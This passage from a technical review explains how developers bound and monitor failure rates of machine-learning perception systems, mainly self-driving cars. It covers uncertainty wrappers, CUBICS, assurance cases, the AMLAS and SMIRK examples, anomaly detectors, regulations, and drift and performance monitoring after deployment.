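- p is an upper limit on the model's failure rate inside the domain;
- q is the probability that the system is outside the domain;
- d is a lower limit on the share of the model's failures that the detector catches;
- g is the share of use outside the domain that the system recognises.

Nobody can test a representative sample of all inputs from outside the domain, so the bound counts every answer to such an input as a failure unless the system detects that it is out of domain.

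In the example, a car must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany, and it may overlook at most 0.2% of them without a warning. The developers want 99.99% confidence. The table shows the highest failure rate that the tests may establish for the model as the calculation takes in more facts:

| Added to the calculation | Highest permitted failure rate of the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20% |
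| A 0.05% chance of being outside the domain, for example across the French border | 0.15% |
| A detector that catches at least 30% of the failures | 0.21% |
| A satellite-positioning check that recognises 49.5% of use outside the domain | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test pictures | 0.15% |

The detector caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but the developers can claim only 30% because the sample of failures is small and the confidence level is high. Label errors can also hide failures. If the model overlooks a stop sign and the label omits it too, the test can count the answer as right. With 100,000 test pictures and no other corrections, allowing for label errors means that the number of observed failures must be below 64 instead of below 149.

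Multiplying overall rates is sound here because Kläs and colleagues measure the detector on the model's failures, in a sample that represents real use. Even with a perfect model, the bound could not fall below 0.025%, the contribution from out-of-domain use that the system does not recognise. This is about 250,000 times the target of one in a billion.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The bound for the stop-sign system is an average over all German streets. An uncertainty wrapper is software around the model that runs while the system is in use and estimates, for each input, an upper limit on the probability that the model's answer is wrong.

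*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the wrapper's two parts. The first deals with input quality. A decision tree sorts the test inputs into groups by factors such as rain or darkness, and the wrapper calculates an upper limit on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. If the model gets 20 of 1,000 pictures in a group wrong, the limit at 95% confidence is 2.9%. If it gets 2 of 100 wrong, the observed error rate is the same, but the limit is 6.2% because there is less evidence.

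The second part estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended scope, for instance from the car's position. If this probability is 1% and the developers count every answer outside the scope as wrong, the limit for the larger group rises from 2.9% to 3.9%.

A wrapper can also serve as a detector if the system rejects every answer whose limit is above, say, 5%. This threshold has a direct meaning, unlike a threshold on a brightness or energy score. To get an upper limit on unnoticed failures, developers multiply each accepted group's limit by how often that group occurs and add the results.

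Sorting inputs into groups makes the limit jump suddenly at the boundaries between them. A picture taken at a visibility of 99 metres may get a much higher limit than one taken at 101 metres, although the model handles both about equally well. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* examines ways to soften these jumps.

Developers also have to check a wrapper's estimates against new data. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). It measures overconfidence separately, because underestimating the error rate, such as estimating 2% when 5% of answers are wrong, is more dangerous than overestimating it.

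### CUBICS: separate evidence for each situation

The *CUBICS* method (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) keeps separate evidence for each combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. It also tracks the uncertainty in each estimate and in how often each situation occurs.

For a situation with r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), as if the developers had seen one more success and one more failure. The uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which is 1 when there are no data and shrinks with more data.

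Herd and colleagues tested a network that finds people in driving pictures. The table shows some of the results:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

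The pooled figure does not show how poor the result was in fog. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate estimates by how often each situation occurs, they got the same overall success rate of 0.653 but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The pooled calculation treats thousands of daytime pictures as if they were also evidence about fog.

Herd and colleagues use the result in fog as an example of a situation that needs more data, but the network probably needs improving too. If the 22 people are independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear daylight.

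In use, the system may be unsure which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear air, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear air. In the experiments, mistakenly counting clear-day results as foggy made the estimate for fog too optimistic. Even a few such mistakes had a visible effect because there were few foggy cases.

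These counts describe the network alone. To estimate unnoticed failures, developers would count a case as a failure only if the network misses a person and the anomaly detector accepts the picture.

### Uncertain profiles, dependent tests and unlisted conditions

An error in the operational profile directly affects the final estimate. In the first example, the residual hazard is 0.1% in the easy condition and 17.1% in the hard one. The system therefore fails unnoticed on 0.27% of inputs if the hard condition makes up 1% of real use, and on 0.95% if it makes up 5%. Further tests of the model and the detector cannot narrow this range. The developers need better records of use to narrow it, or they can base their claim on the higher figure.

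Tests drawn at random from real use have the right mix of conditions only for the places and seasons in which the developers collected them. The method of Zhao and colleagues needs data in the same proportions as real use. Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect equal amounts for each category instead, and suggest reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products. CUBICS accounts for chance variation in the frequencies but not for bias in how the data were collected. A wrapper's limit for one group stays valid when that group becomes more common, unless the mix within the group also changes, for example if a larger share of the rain is heavy.

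Dependent tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 2,995 pictures in about five minutes, but a single drive on a sunny morning does not support a claim that the system fails unnoticed at most 0.1% of the time. Even if the 2,995 pictures come from about 300 scenes with ten pictures each, the system may either handle a whole scene or fail on all of it. In that case the developers have only about 300 independent tests, enough to claim a rate of at most 1%.

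None of the methods automatically accounts for correlated data. Kläs and colleagues list correlation as a threat but leave it out of their formula. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent pictures, and disturbed copies of the same picture are not independent. Herd and colleagues count each person as a separate trial, although several people may appear in one picture, and they acknowledge that failures may cluster. Developers should treat each drive or scene as one unit when they calculate the uncertainty.

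Conditions missing from the list are the hardest to account for. CUBICS relies on its situations covering everything the system will meet, but adding more situations soon leaves too little data for each, since ten factors with three values each give 59,049 situations. Zhao and colleagues' method covers all possible inputs in principle, but it relies on the classifier's own answers in cells without data.

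A cautious solution is to add "everything else" to the formula as one more condition and assume that its error rate and miss rate are both 100%. The developers can estimate an upper limit on its frequency with the same sample-size calculation as before. If 2,995 random inputs from real use all belong to listed conditions, they can claim with 95% confidence that unlisted conditions make up less than 0.1% of use, so they add 0.1 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Reducing this addition to one in a billion would take 3 billion inputs.

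The anomaly detector will probably catch some of the unlisted conditions, but Kläs and colleagues see no sound way to measure how many, because nobody has a representative sample of them. They recommend using such a detector as a last line of defence and leaving it out of the calculation.

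## Writing the assurance case

A regulator who receives an estimated failure rate also needs to know which tests it is based on and what the developers assumed. An assurance case usually sets this out as a tree. The claim at the top rests on a few narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence such as a test report. For every claim, the developers should write down the assumption that links it to its evidence, and the finding that would make them withdraw it. Safety engineers call such a finding a defeater.

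### A claim tree for the car in fog

The top claim is that the car is acceptably safe in its operating domain. It depends on three other claims: the classifier is robust inside stated limits, the detector identifies in time when the car leaves those limits, and the fallback is safe.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is acceptably safe in its domain | Estimated rate of unnoticed failures in use | The records of use represent the roads and seasons ahead | A common condition that the records lack |
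| The classifier is right on at least 80% of pictures at 100 metres or more | Fog test with 840 of 1,000 scenes right at 100 metres | Simulated fog affects the classifier as real fog does | Accuracy below 80% on real roads at a measured 100 metres |
| The detector rejects pictures taken below 88 metres within half a second | Joint test on held-out scenes, with the delay measured | The cars on the road have the same camera as the test car | A disturbance that causes more errors but no more rejections |
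| After a rejection, the car stops safely | Braking trials and simulated stops in the same fog | The car has somewhere safe to stop | Collisions from behind during simulated stops |

The three lower claims do not prove the top one. When visibility is 100 metres, the classifier passes its test but still misclassifies 160 of 1,000 pictures, and the detector has to accept pictures taken at that visibility. The developers therefore also need the estimate of unnoticed failures and a reason why one misclassified picture rarely causes harm. For example, the car might combine several pictures before it acts.

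Whether one claim holds also depends on the numbers in the others. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, the alarm takes half a second, and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before the alarm and 40 metres while braking, 50 in total, so it can stop within 88 metres. If the fallback is a driver who needs four seconds to take over, the car covers another 80 metres and needs 130 in total, so the same detector is too slow.

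Developers also have to decide how much the case should rely on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two approaches in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Developers can seek assurance in the model itself, through careful training and testing, or they can rely on it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that guard it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, because testing alone cannot justify very high confidence and nobody understands the inner workings of a trained model well enough to justify the remaining confidence.

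The anomaly detector acts as a guard, but it is often itself a trained network that uses input from the same camera as the model it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for a self-driving car can hardly avoid machine learning, since it also has to perceive the road. They suggest guarding the learned guard with simpler or different systems, ending with one that engineers can assure by conventional means. For the car, this last guard might be a fixed rule that lowers the maximum speed when a roadside weather station reports fog.

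### AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages:

1. Scope: decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Requirements: turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
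3. Data: prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and show that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate.
4. Learning: train the model, test it on the internal set and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verification: test the model on data that had no influence on its development.
6. Deployment: test the model inside the whole system, list its known errors and show that the system can tolerate them.

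Each stage ends with an argument, and the full process produces 34 items of evidence and documentation. AMLAS provides templates for these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link claims to the reasoning, assumptions and evidence behind them. Robustness appears as a requirement in stage 2 and as test results in stage 5. A detector can also appear in stage 2, but it belongs mainly in stage 6, as part of the system's response to known errors.

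### SMIRK, a worked example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They kept its operating domain very simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK works in four steps:

1. The radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
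2. A YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture.
3. If it finds one, the detector, an autoencoder, rebuilds the part of the picture around the person and rejects the picture if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.
4. If the detector accepts the picture and the object passes some plausibility rules, the car brakes.

The detector can cancel braking but never start it. If the network misses a pedestrian, the picture does not reach the detector.

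Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They considered a missed pedestrian more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking, which is the hazard the detector addresses. When the detector rejects an output, the driver is left in charge. Rejecting a correct output normally just makes a system less available, but here it creates the other hazard, a missed pedestrian.

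Under its robustness requirements, SMIRK must recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. To test this, the researchers measured performance separately for groups such as running, partly hidden, male, female and child pedestrians, which are all variations within the domain. The published tests do not include noise, blur or camera faults, so the case provides no evidence about a robustness domain that includes such disturbances.

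Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests on 208,884 pictures. The table gives the results for pedestrians and objects within 80 metres, unless it states another distance.

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
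| False detections per 100 pictures | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network cannot meet the limit on false detections without the detector. The detector rejected all the simple shapes, such as pyramids, that stood in for other objects. The 23 remaining false detections were badly placed boxes around real people, for whom braking would have been right.

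The detector removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, raising the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row of the table is doubtful. The written requirement allows at most 1% of runs to have more than one miss, whereas the test report applies a limit of 3%. With the detector, 2.3% of runs had more than one miss, so SMIRK meets the limit in the test report but not the written requirement.

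The results for separate groups show a more serious problem. Of the 2,762 rejected detections, 2,546 were of the only adult man in the verification set, a construction worker. The detector rejected 3.8% of the network's correct detections of him, compared with 0.02% for the woman in the same set. All the rejections occurred within 50 metres. The development pictures showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the detector probably treated the worker's clothing as unusual. The published list of SMIRK's known errors includes partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the detector's poor performance at close range, but not the construction worker.

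Tests of the whole system did not expose this. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. The two pedestrians it hit had started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. Four of the encounters involved the construction worker. If SMIRK failed to brake for him 4% of the time, it would still have an 85% chance of braking in all four.

SMIRK also never braked for a simple shape in 26 tests. The researchers chose 13 combinations of conditions and then repeated each with small random changes, so the tests were not a random sample of real use. Even if they had been, the result would show only that the rate of ghost braking is below about 11%, with 95% confidence.

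### What the simulator leaves out

A simulated road contains only what a script puts there, so SMIRK's development images showed people, empty roads and cylinders, with little variation apart from moving clouds. Borg and colleagues regard the lack of variety among non-pedestrian examples as a particular limit of simulated data. Good results on cones and pyramids are weak evidence of how the system will handle dogs, road signs or bags blown across the road.

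The radar was simplified too, with one signal for all pedestrians and another for all shapes. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic signals might have changed the system test results. In earlier work, they had also found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators.

Another gap in the assurance case is that it relies on clear daylight without showing that SMIRK would detect nightfall or heavy fog. The anomaly detector at first received the whole picture, and early results suggested that it could detect these conditions. But a cone changes so little of a whole picture that the detector could not reliably reject one, so the researchers gave it only the area around the detected object. In the published tests, this final version rejects simple shapes, but there are no results for fog or darkness.

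Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK is valuable because they published the data, code and argument so that others can look for problems like these.

### The detector needs its own argument

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the main requirement on the anomaly detector is that it reject inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK has general limits on missed pedestrians but no limit on how many correct detections the anomaly detector may reject.

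Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, treat the model as a doer and the detector as its checker. Since the system relies on the checker to catch the doer's mistakes, they want even more rigorous engineering for the detector, which is often a trained model too. They propose two requirements that developers can test separately:

- The detector accepts only inputs inside the operating domain.
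- The detector accepts only inputs on which the model is certain.

For the second requirement, developers can check, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, whether the model's answer is correct and then whether it stays the same on many slightly altered copies of the input. They should not rely on the model's own confidence, which can be too high. If the classifier labels a picture "vehicle ahead" but answers "road clear" for 12 of 100 altered copies, the developers could count the picture as uncertain and expect the detector to reject it. They may only need to show that the model's error rate on accepted inputs, the selective risk, is below a set limit, rather than find the exact boundary of certainty.

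A detector that rejects everything meets both requirements. Developers therefore need a third requirement: a minimum share of valid inputs that the detector must accept in each important group. If SMIRK's developers had allowed the detector to reject at most 0.1% of correct detections for each type of pedestrian, it would have failed the test for the construction worker.

Developers should test the detector on data that is independent of the data they used to build it and set its threshold. On SMIRK's internal test set, the detector removed 431 false detections within 80 metres and rejected 20 of 101,320 correct ones (0.02%). On the verification set, which had different people and shapes, it rejected 2,762 of 151,976 correct detections (1.8%), about 90 times the rate on the internal test set.

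The test data must also include inputs from outside the operating domain, so that testers can check whether the detector rejects them. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting everything that a fleet with the same camera setup records over a long period, such as a year. To do this, a carmaker could first sell the cameras as part of a driver-assistance system, which people use in all weathers, and later add self-driving within a narrower domain.

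Picture-based detectors cannot check some limits of the domain. If the domain is Munich, a camera picture will rarely show whether the car is in Munich or another German city. The developers should either check that limit with satellite positioning or describe the domain by features a camera can see.

### Combining separate results

Different teams often test the model, the detector and the fallback, and each team writes its own report. Zhao criticises this practice in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026). Results from robustness tests, attacks and other evaluations come in different formats, and developers have no formal rules for combining them into a claim about the whole system. A model that passed its laboratory tests can then become a weakness in the finished product.

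Zhao proposes storing each result as an assertion that software can read. Each assertion has six parts: an identifier for the property, a description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the context. For example, an assertion might record that an image classifier correctly classifies 85% of pictures under a stated attack. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the tested model, so nobody can mistakenly attach the result to a later version.

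Three kinds of rule then connect the assertions:

- Propagation calculates a new value when a component changes. If a chatbot's developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 80% to 8,000 with an accuracy of 95%, the combined accuracy is 92%.
- Aggregation combines values from parallel components. Zhao suggests the lower value as a cautious estimate for two models that vote.
- Dependency makes one claim valid only if another holds. For example, a model's test score counts only if its training finished properly.

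Software could use the fingerprints and dependencies to block a release if the developers had retrained the classifier but tested the detector only with the old classifier.

The rules for combining values are less reliable. Suppose two voting models are right on 80% and 60% of attacked pictures. The cautious rule gives 60% for the combined system. But if the models never fail on the same picture, both are right on only 40%, and the system could be right on only those pictures if the wrong answer wins every time the models disagree.

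A model and its detector raise the same difficulty. If the model's error rate is e and the detector rejects a share r of the inputs, the residual hazard can lie anywhere between

max(0, e − r) and min(e, 1 − r)

For the car's classifier and detector at a visibility of 70 metres, this range was 0 to 0.30. A sound rule would have to return the whole range, and only a joint test can narrow it. Developers who adopt the proposal should therefore store the joint result as a separate assertion.

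Zhao illustrates the framework with one example, a chatbot that looks up documents, but does not test whether the combined values predict how a real system performs.

### What the rules require

An assurance case also has to show that the system meets the rules that apply to it. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, while the other two documents in the table are a voluntary specification for road vehicles and guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

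| Document | Robustness | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attacks such as adversarial examples | Mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but no anomaly detector |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The model must perform acceptably under reasonably expected variations that do not change an input's meaning | Covers safety measures during operation, and a new assessment after updates |
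| EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) | Applicants show that the model is stable and robust, including in adverse conditions | The system checks that its inputs stay within the operating domain and informs the user |

A classifier for medical recordings could fall directly under Article 15, but not every system in the table of a safety engineer's concerns does. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws, which must take its requirements into account. An amendment has moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

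The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing harmonised standards for the Act. If a developer follows such a standard, the authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. Developers should therefore check the listing before they rely on a draft.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to issue than a full international standard. Scholz and colleagues explain that it connects training data, model design and test results to the safety argument for the whole vehicle. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but not well enough. Developers have little guidance on combining the three documents, and Scholz and colleagues warn of duplicated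 work and inconsistent safety practices. ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks, so an assurance case based on it needs a separate security argument.

None of these documents sets a general pass mark for robustness or detection. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents while developing a certification scheme. They found that regulations and technical standards do not clearly specify which methods and measures to use, and identified 95 technical methods to help fill the gap. They also note that researchers developed most robustness-testing software separately from the rules, so it is unclear whether the software is suitable for showing compliance. A model's developers therefore have to justify their choice of test and limit in the assurance case, as they would under the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

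### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can use these questions to find weak points in a case:

1. Which conditions, harms and failure rate does the top claim cover, and who has accepted the remaining risk?
2. Do the operating domain, the robustness tests and the detector's threshold use the same quantities? A domain that excludes "bad weather" cannot be compared with a test in metres of visibility.
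3. Are the limits in the test report the same as those in the requirements?
4. Which versions of the model, detector, threshold and hardware produced each result?
5. Did the developers test the model and detector on the same inputs, and do they report missed errors and false alarms for each disturbance?
6. What do the valid inputs that the detector rejects have in common? A low average can hide one type of person whom the system often fails to protect.
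7. Which data did the developers use to set the threshold, and how different are the data they used to test it?
8. How long does the fallback take, and what happens if the detector triggers it by mistake?
9. Which simulated results have the developers repeated with real sensors?
10. What finding would defeat each claim, and who has tried to find it?

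## Keeping the evidence valid after deployment

The assurance case for the car in fog assumes that future roads, cameras and weather will resemble those in the tests. Once customers are driving the car, the developers can check this assumption and look for conditions that nobody listed. They need a routine that they repeat for as long as the car is in use:

1. Log every input that the detector rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, with the model's answer, the detector's score and the software versions.
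2. Have people label the logged inputs with the correct answers.
3. Sort the results into false alarms, caught errors and missed errors.
4. Compare the rates with those from the joint test, separately for each condition.
5. Add any new conditions to the robustness tests.
6. Revise the model, the threshold or the operating domain where necessary, and repeat the tests that the change affects.

Pictures taken in fog are difficult to label, because a person may not see the lorry either. The developers can often find the correct label from pictures taken a few seconds later, when the car is closer, or from radar data.

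*AssuranceOps*, an article by the Norwegian certification company DNV, recommends reopening the assurance case whenever the system changes, someone detects a problem or new evidence affects a claim. Its examples of change include gradual wear of a ship's camera and new ports with unfamiliar objects. It warns that teams who maintain these cases by hand often update them only sporadically after release.

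### Why developers also need to label accepted inputs

Missed errors never trigger an alarm, so developers who study only the alarms cannot find them. Suppose the car fleet logs the results for 100,000 pictures in a month, and the developers label 1,000 of the rejected pictures and 1,000 of the accepted ones:

| | Pictures | Labelled | Wrong answers among those labelled | Estimated errors in total |
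|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,200 caught |
| Accepted | 96,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 1,920 missed |

If the developers checked only the alarms, they would learn that 70% of rejections are false alarms, and might loosen the threshold. The sample of accepted inputs shows that the detector catches only 38% of the classifier's errors, and a looser threshold would let even more through. The number of alarms is also misleading, because if a fault makes the detector accept twice as many of the classifier's errors, there are fewer alarms and the system appears to have improved.

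Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true number of missed errors could be from about 1,200 to 2,900. The developers can narrow this range by labelling more pictures from conditions where they expect errors, as long as they weight the results. If they label one in ten foggy pictures and one in a hundred of the rest, an error in a foggy picture counts as 10 errors and an error in any other picture counts as 100. They should still label some pictures from every condition, because unexpected errors could occur in any of them.

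The right response depends on what the errors have in common:

| What the labels show | Response |
|---|---|
| Missed errors in a condition already tested | Check whether the simulated disturbance matches the real one, then improve the model or tighten the threshold |
| Missed errors in a new condition, such as spray from lorry tyres | Add spray to the robustness tests, and keep the car out of it until the results are known |
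| False alarms that share a feature, such as one type of clothing | Test the model on that feature, and add examples to the detector's data if the model passes |
| Many caught errors in a common condition | Improve the model, because the car is using its fallback too often |

Developers should set aside some of the labelled pictures before making any of these changes. If they retrain the classifier on all the pictures of spray, they will have none left for an independent test.

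### One unusual input or a change in the whole stream

An anomaly detector judges one input at a time, so it can miss small amounts of drift, which is gradual change across the whole stream of inputs. Suppose its scores for ordinary pictures follow a bell curve, with a threshold that rejects 2% of them. As the camera's lens wears, every score rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The detector now rejects 4%, and hardly any of the other pictures look suspicious on their own. But the average score over 1,000 independent pictures has risen by more than nine times its own standard deviation.

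A common test for drift is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It compares a reference sample with a recent one by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For the car, the developers could apply it to the contrast of the pictures:

1. Take 1,000 pictures from before deployment and 1,000 recent ones.
2. For every possible contrast value, calculate the share of each sample that lies below it.
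3. Find the value at which the two shares differ most. If 30% of the reference pictures and 38% of the recent ones have a contrast below 0.4, and no other gap is larger, the result is 0.08.
4. Compare this with the gap that chance alone would exceed 5% of the time, which is about 0.06 for samples of this size.

The gap is above the limit, so it counts as drift. With 200 pictures in each sample, the limit would be about 0.14 and the same gap would not count. A team that runs the test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

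The test result also depends on which pictures the developers use as the reference. If they compare each week's pictures with the previous week's, they may never notice a lens that wears slowly. If they always compare with pictures from before deployment, the test may report drift every winter, so they need a reference for each season.

Testing each property separately misses changes in how properties vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy, another two-sample test, compares all the properties jointly. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on a table of about 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, with artificial drift added. An approximate version of maximum mean discrepancy detected strong drift 80.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised an alarm every time, even without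 drift, because some columns resembled identification numbers and always differed between the samples. A car's developers would have the same problem if they tested frame numbers or dates. Even the better methods could not reliably detect drift that affected less than 0.6% of the records.

A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, which may or may not make the model less accurate. A model can also become less accurate when its inputs haven't changed. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the answers. If doctors change their criteria for an abnormal EEG, for example, some of the model's answers become wrong although the recordings stay the same, so no test of the recordings alone can detect the problem.

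### Detecting performance loss without labels

Labels can be expensive or arrive late, so developers would like a label-free test that reacts to drift only when the model gets worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose such a test, D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M relies on the observation that different versions of a model tend to disagree more on inputs where performance has dropped.

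To avoid training many networks, D3M gives one network a final layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each input. Drawing from this range yields many slightly different sets of answers. The method has three stages:

1. Train the network and its final layer on labelled data. The average over the range of logits gives the model's normal answer.
2. Draw a batch of ordinary inputs that were not used in training. For each set of sampled answers, calculate the share that differ from the normal answers, and record the largest share. Repeat this for many batches.
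3. In use, calculate the same figure for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values.

If 90% of the ordinary batches had a largest disagreement below 12%, a new batch with 18% would raise an alarm. By design, about one in ten ordinary batches would also raise an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to make models worse: heart patients from other hospitals, a new collection of photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from other hospitals. The table compares how often D3M and Detectron, an earlier method that also measures disagreement, raised an alarm.

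| Change | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Heart patients | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue slides | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

Detectron did better in most of these tests, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune a network during use. D3M needs neither, which makes it more practical for a hospital that may not keep patients' records for this purpose. But D3M's results varied widely. For heart patients and batches of 50, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a developer who trains it once could get a detector much worse than the average.

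A further experiment tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed on later records, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on growing shares of other age groups, its performance clearly fell and D3M detected the change.

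The mathematical guarantees for D3M hold only under assumptions about the kind of change. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the sampled answers lack variety, because only the final layer varies. This could be a serious weakness in fog: if the earlier layers no longer register the lorry, every version may output "road clear", leaving no disagreement to measure. Developers can therefore use D3M to decide when to label more inputs, but it cannot replace the labelled sample of accepted inputs.

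### Updating confidence in a safety claim

The labelled results should also change how much the developers rely on each claim in the assurance case. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to do this automatically. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), as in the CUBICS method, and

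b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

Their example is a network that finds traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it performs well enough. In use, a safety performance indicator checks every frame and records a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method updates the claim in two steps:

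1. It adds the new observations to the old ones, which reduces the uncertainty.
2. If there were violations, it moves part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations.

Suppose that two of ten frames are violations, and that the share of belief moved in the second step equals the disbelief in the indicator. The update then works out as follows:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
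|---|---|---|---|
| Claim before the update | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Indicator: 8 frames without a violation, 2 with | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Claim after adding the observations | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| Claim after the penalty (0.955 × 0.167 moved to disbelief) | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

Simply adding the observations would barely change the belief, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The penalty lowers the belief immediately, and returning it to 0.95 would take about 7,600 frames without a violation. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues start with more uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data, so new evidence changes the belief more in their simulation. Their simulated belief also fell quickly after violations and recovered slowly.

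They deliberately chose this imbalance so that the method reacts quickly to danger. The belief is therefore useful as a warning but does not estimate how often the network fails. If one frame in ten were a violation, the belief would fall to about 0.4 after 100 frames, even though 90 had passed. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only if a drop persists for a set period, so that operators do not keep changing the system back and forth.

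The indicator can also create false confidence. A network that missed four of ten cones in every frame would never violate it, so confidence in the claim would stay high. Frames without cones count as successes, so an hour on a road with no cones would raise confidence in cone detection. Developers could fix both problems by counting only frames that contain cones and setting a limit closer to the required performance.

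Two further conditions are hard to meet on real roads. The method needs the position of every cone, which the simulator provides but a real car's developers must get from labels or another sensor. It also needs successive groups of frames to be independent, but a parked van that hides the cones in one group probably hides them in the next.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but a lot of work, and developers might put off useful improvements to avoid it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting the claims after a change into valid, invalid and uncertain. Developers then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, in an order based on importance for safety and the effort required. The researchers have so far implemented only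 the pre-deployment part of their framework, for a robot that inspects a nuclear store, so there are no results yet on how well the sorting works.

For the car in fog, the sorting might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that can stay | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Braking trials, if the timing is the same | Robustness tests, threshold setting, joint test | The model makes different errors, and the detector's scores may have moved |
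| New camera | The written operating domain | Every test that uses pictures, and the alarm delay | Both components receive different pictures of the same scene |
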